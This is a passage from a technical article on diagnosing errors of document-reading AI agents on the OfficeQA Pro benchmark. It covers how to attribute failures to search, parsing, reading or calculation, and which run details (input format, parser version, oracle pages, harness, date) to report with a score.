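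Some researchers classify errors by rule instead. *UniDoc* (2025) counts an error as a retrieval failure if the model missed any of the evidence pages and as a reasoning failure if it had them all. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) sorted 3,273 wrong answers from 17 agent systems and attributed 1,167 of them (35.7 percent) to retrieval because the agent never found the right document. The weakest models' failures were mostly refusals to answer, while the strongest models' were mostly comprehension failures, in which the model found the document but answered incorrectly.

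Rules like these are quick and consistent, but they have no category for parsing errors. If the agent opens the right report and its parsing software turns 418 into 413, the rule classifies the mistake as a comprehension error. The more a test relies on scans, the more these rules will overcount reading errors.

*DocTrace* (2026) groups its scores by how much of the evidence its search stage found. It scored 26.7 when the search found some of the evidence pages and 11.2 when it found none. Comparisons like this are useful, but each score covers different questions, and questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to answer. Supplying oracle pages for every question avoids this problem.

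The biggest difficulty is that an answer can fail for several reasons at once. Databricks attributes a failure rate of 40 to 50 percent to parsing errors when its agents worked from PDFs. If this is the share of wrong answers caused by parsing errors, we can compare it with the share that became correct when the agents used parsed files.

| Agent, whole archive as PDFs | Wrong answers | Attributed to parsing (40–50%) | Net gain from parsed files |
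|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 28–35 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 34–43 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 109 | 44–55 | 15 |

The labels attribute a much larger share of errors to parsing than the reruns do, partly because a wrong answer can have more than one cause. Suppose the agent misreads 418 and has also opened an issue that a later issue revised. A labeller who sees the misread digit will blame parsing, but the answer would still be wrong if the digit were corrected. Databricks' parser also made errors, and some answers that were right with PDFs may have become wrong with parsed text. The labels estimate how often parsing went wrong, while the reruns estimate how many more answers would be correct with one particular parser, which is the number someone needs when deciding whether to pay for it.

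Labelling only the wrong answers also misses correct ones that rest on bad evidence. According to *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, *DocScope* found that correct answers often lacked a complete chain of evidence. If a parsing error makes a model read 413, but the model finds the correct total of 1,001 printed elsewhere and reports it, the answer is marked correct and the parsing error goes unlabelled.

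Together, the reruns show how large each loss is, and a labelled sample of the remaining errors shows what to fix next. For the shipping company's total, a labeller with a log of the run could check these points in order and stop at the first "no".

| Question for the labeller | A "no" means |
|---|---|
| Did the system open the page with this year's table? | Search error |
| Does the text it received say 418, under the right heading? | Parsing error |
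| Did the model use 418, 356 and 227? | Reading error |
| Did it get 1,001? | Calculation error |

Where possible, the labeller should correct the error and rerun the question to find out whether anything else was wrong. Having two people label the same sample independently shows how reliable the categories are. If the model received only a page image, the labeller can't check the input text, because there is none.

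### What to report with a score

Runs of OfficeQA Pro can test different things because they can differ in input format and in how much error they allow. Databricks' *OfficeQA*, the benchmark's project page, offers the archive as PDFs, structured parser output and plain text, and recommends the plain text. Its grading example allows an error of 1 percent. EvalScope's *OfficeQA* also gives the agent parsed text and allows 1 percent. Databricks' score of 48.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, however, comes from a run that used the PDFs and required exact answers. A score reported without its input format and error tolerance could come from either kind of run.

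The OfficeQA Pro experiments give an idea of how far each undisclosed choice can move a score.

| What to report | Example from the OfficeQA Pro experiments |
|---|---|
| File route: PDFs, page images or extracted text | GPT-5.4's agent, 36.1% to 56.4% |
| Parser, with its version and settings | Average of three models, 31.1% to 50.4% |
| Pages supplied: all of them, retrieved ones or oracle pages | Gemini's agent, 18.1% to 39.1% |
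| Harness and tools | Gemini on parsed files, 29.3% to 42.9% |

The parser's version matters because these products change quickly. If a report names only Extend, readers can't tell whether the model was given output from the version that missed nearly every chart in LlamaIndex's April 2026 test or from the newer one that did well on charts in November.

The date of the run also matters if the agent had web search. The agent could find the questions and answers more easily before May 2026, when Databricks moved them from GitHub to a site where people must request access.

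The most useful addition is a score from gold text, with the same model, questions, prompt and grader. If there is no gold text, a score from oracle pages is next best, as long as the report includes the format of those pages. A full report for GPT-5.4 in the Treasury test could be one sentence: "In March 2026, in OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.4 answered 48 of 133 questions exactly when given the whole archive of PDFs without text layers, and 87 when given the oracle pages as text from Databricks' parser; there was no gold-text run."
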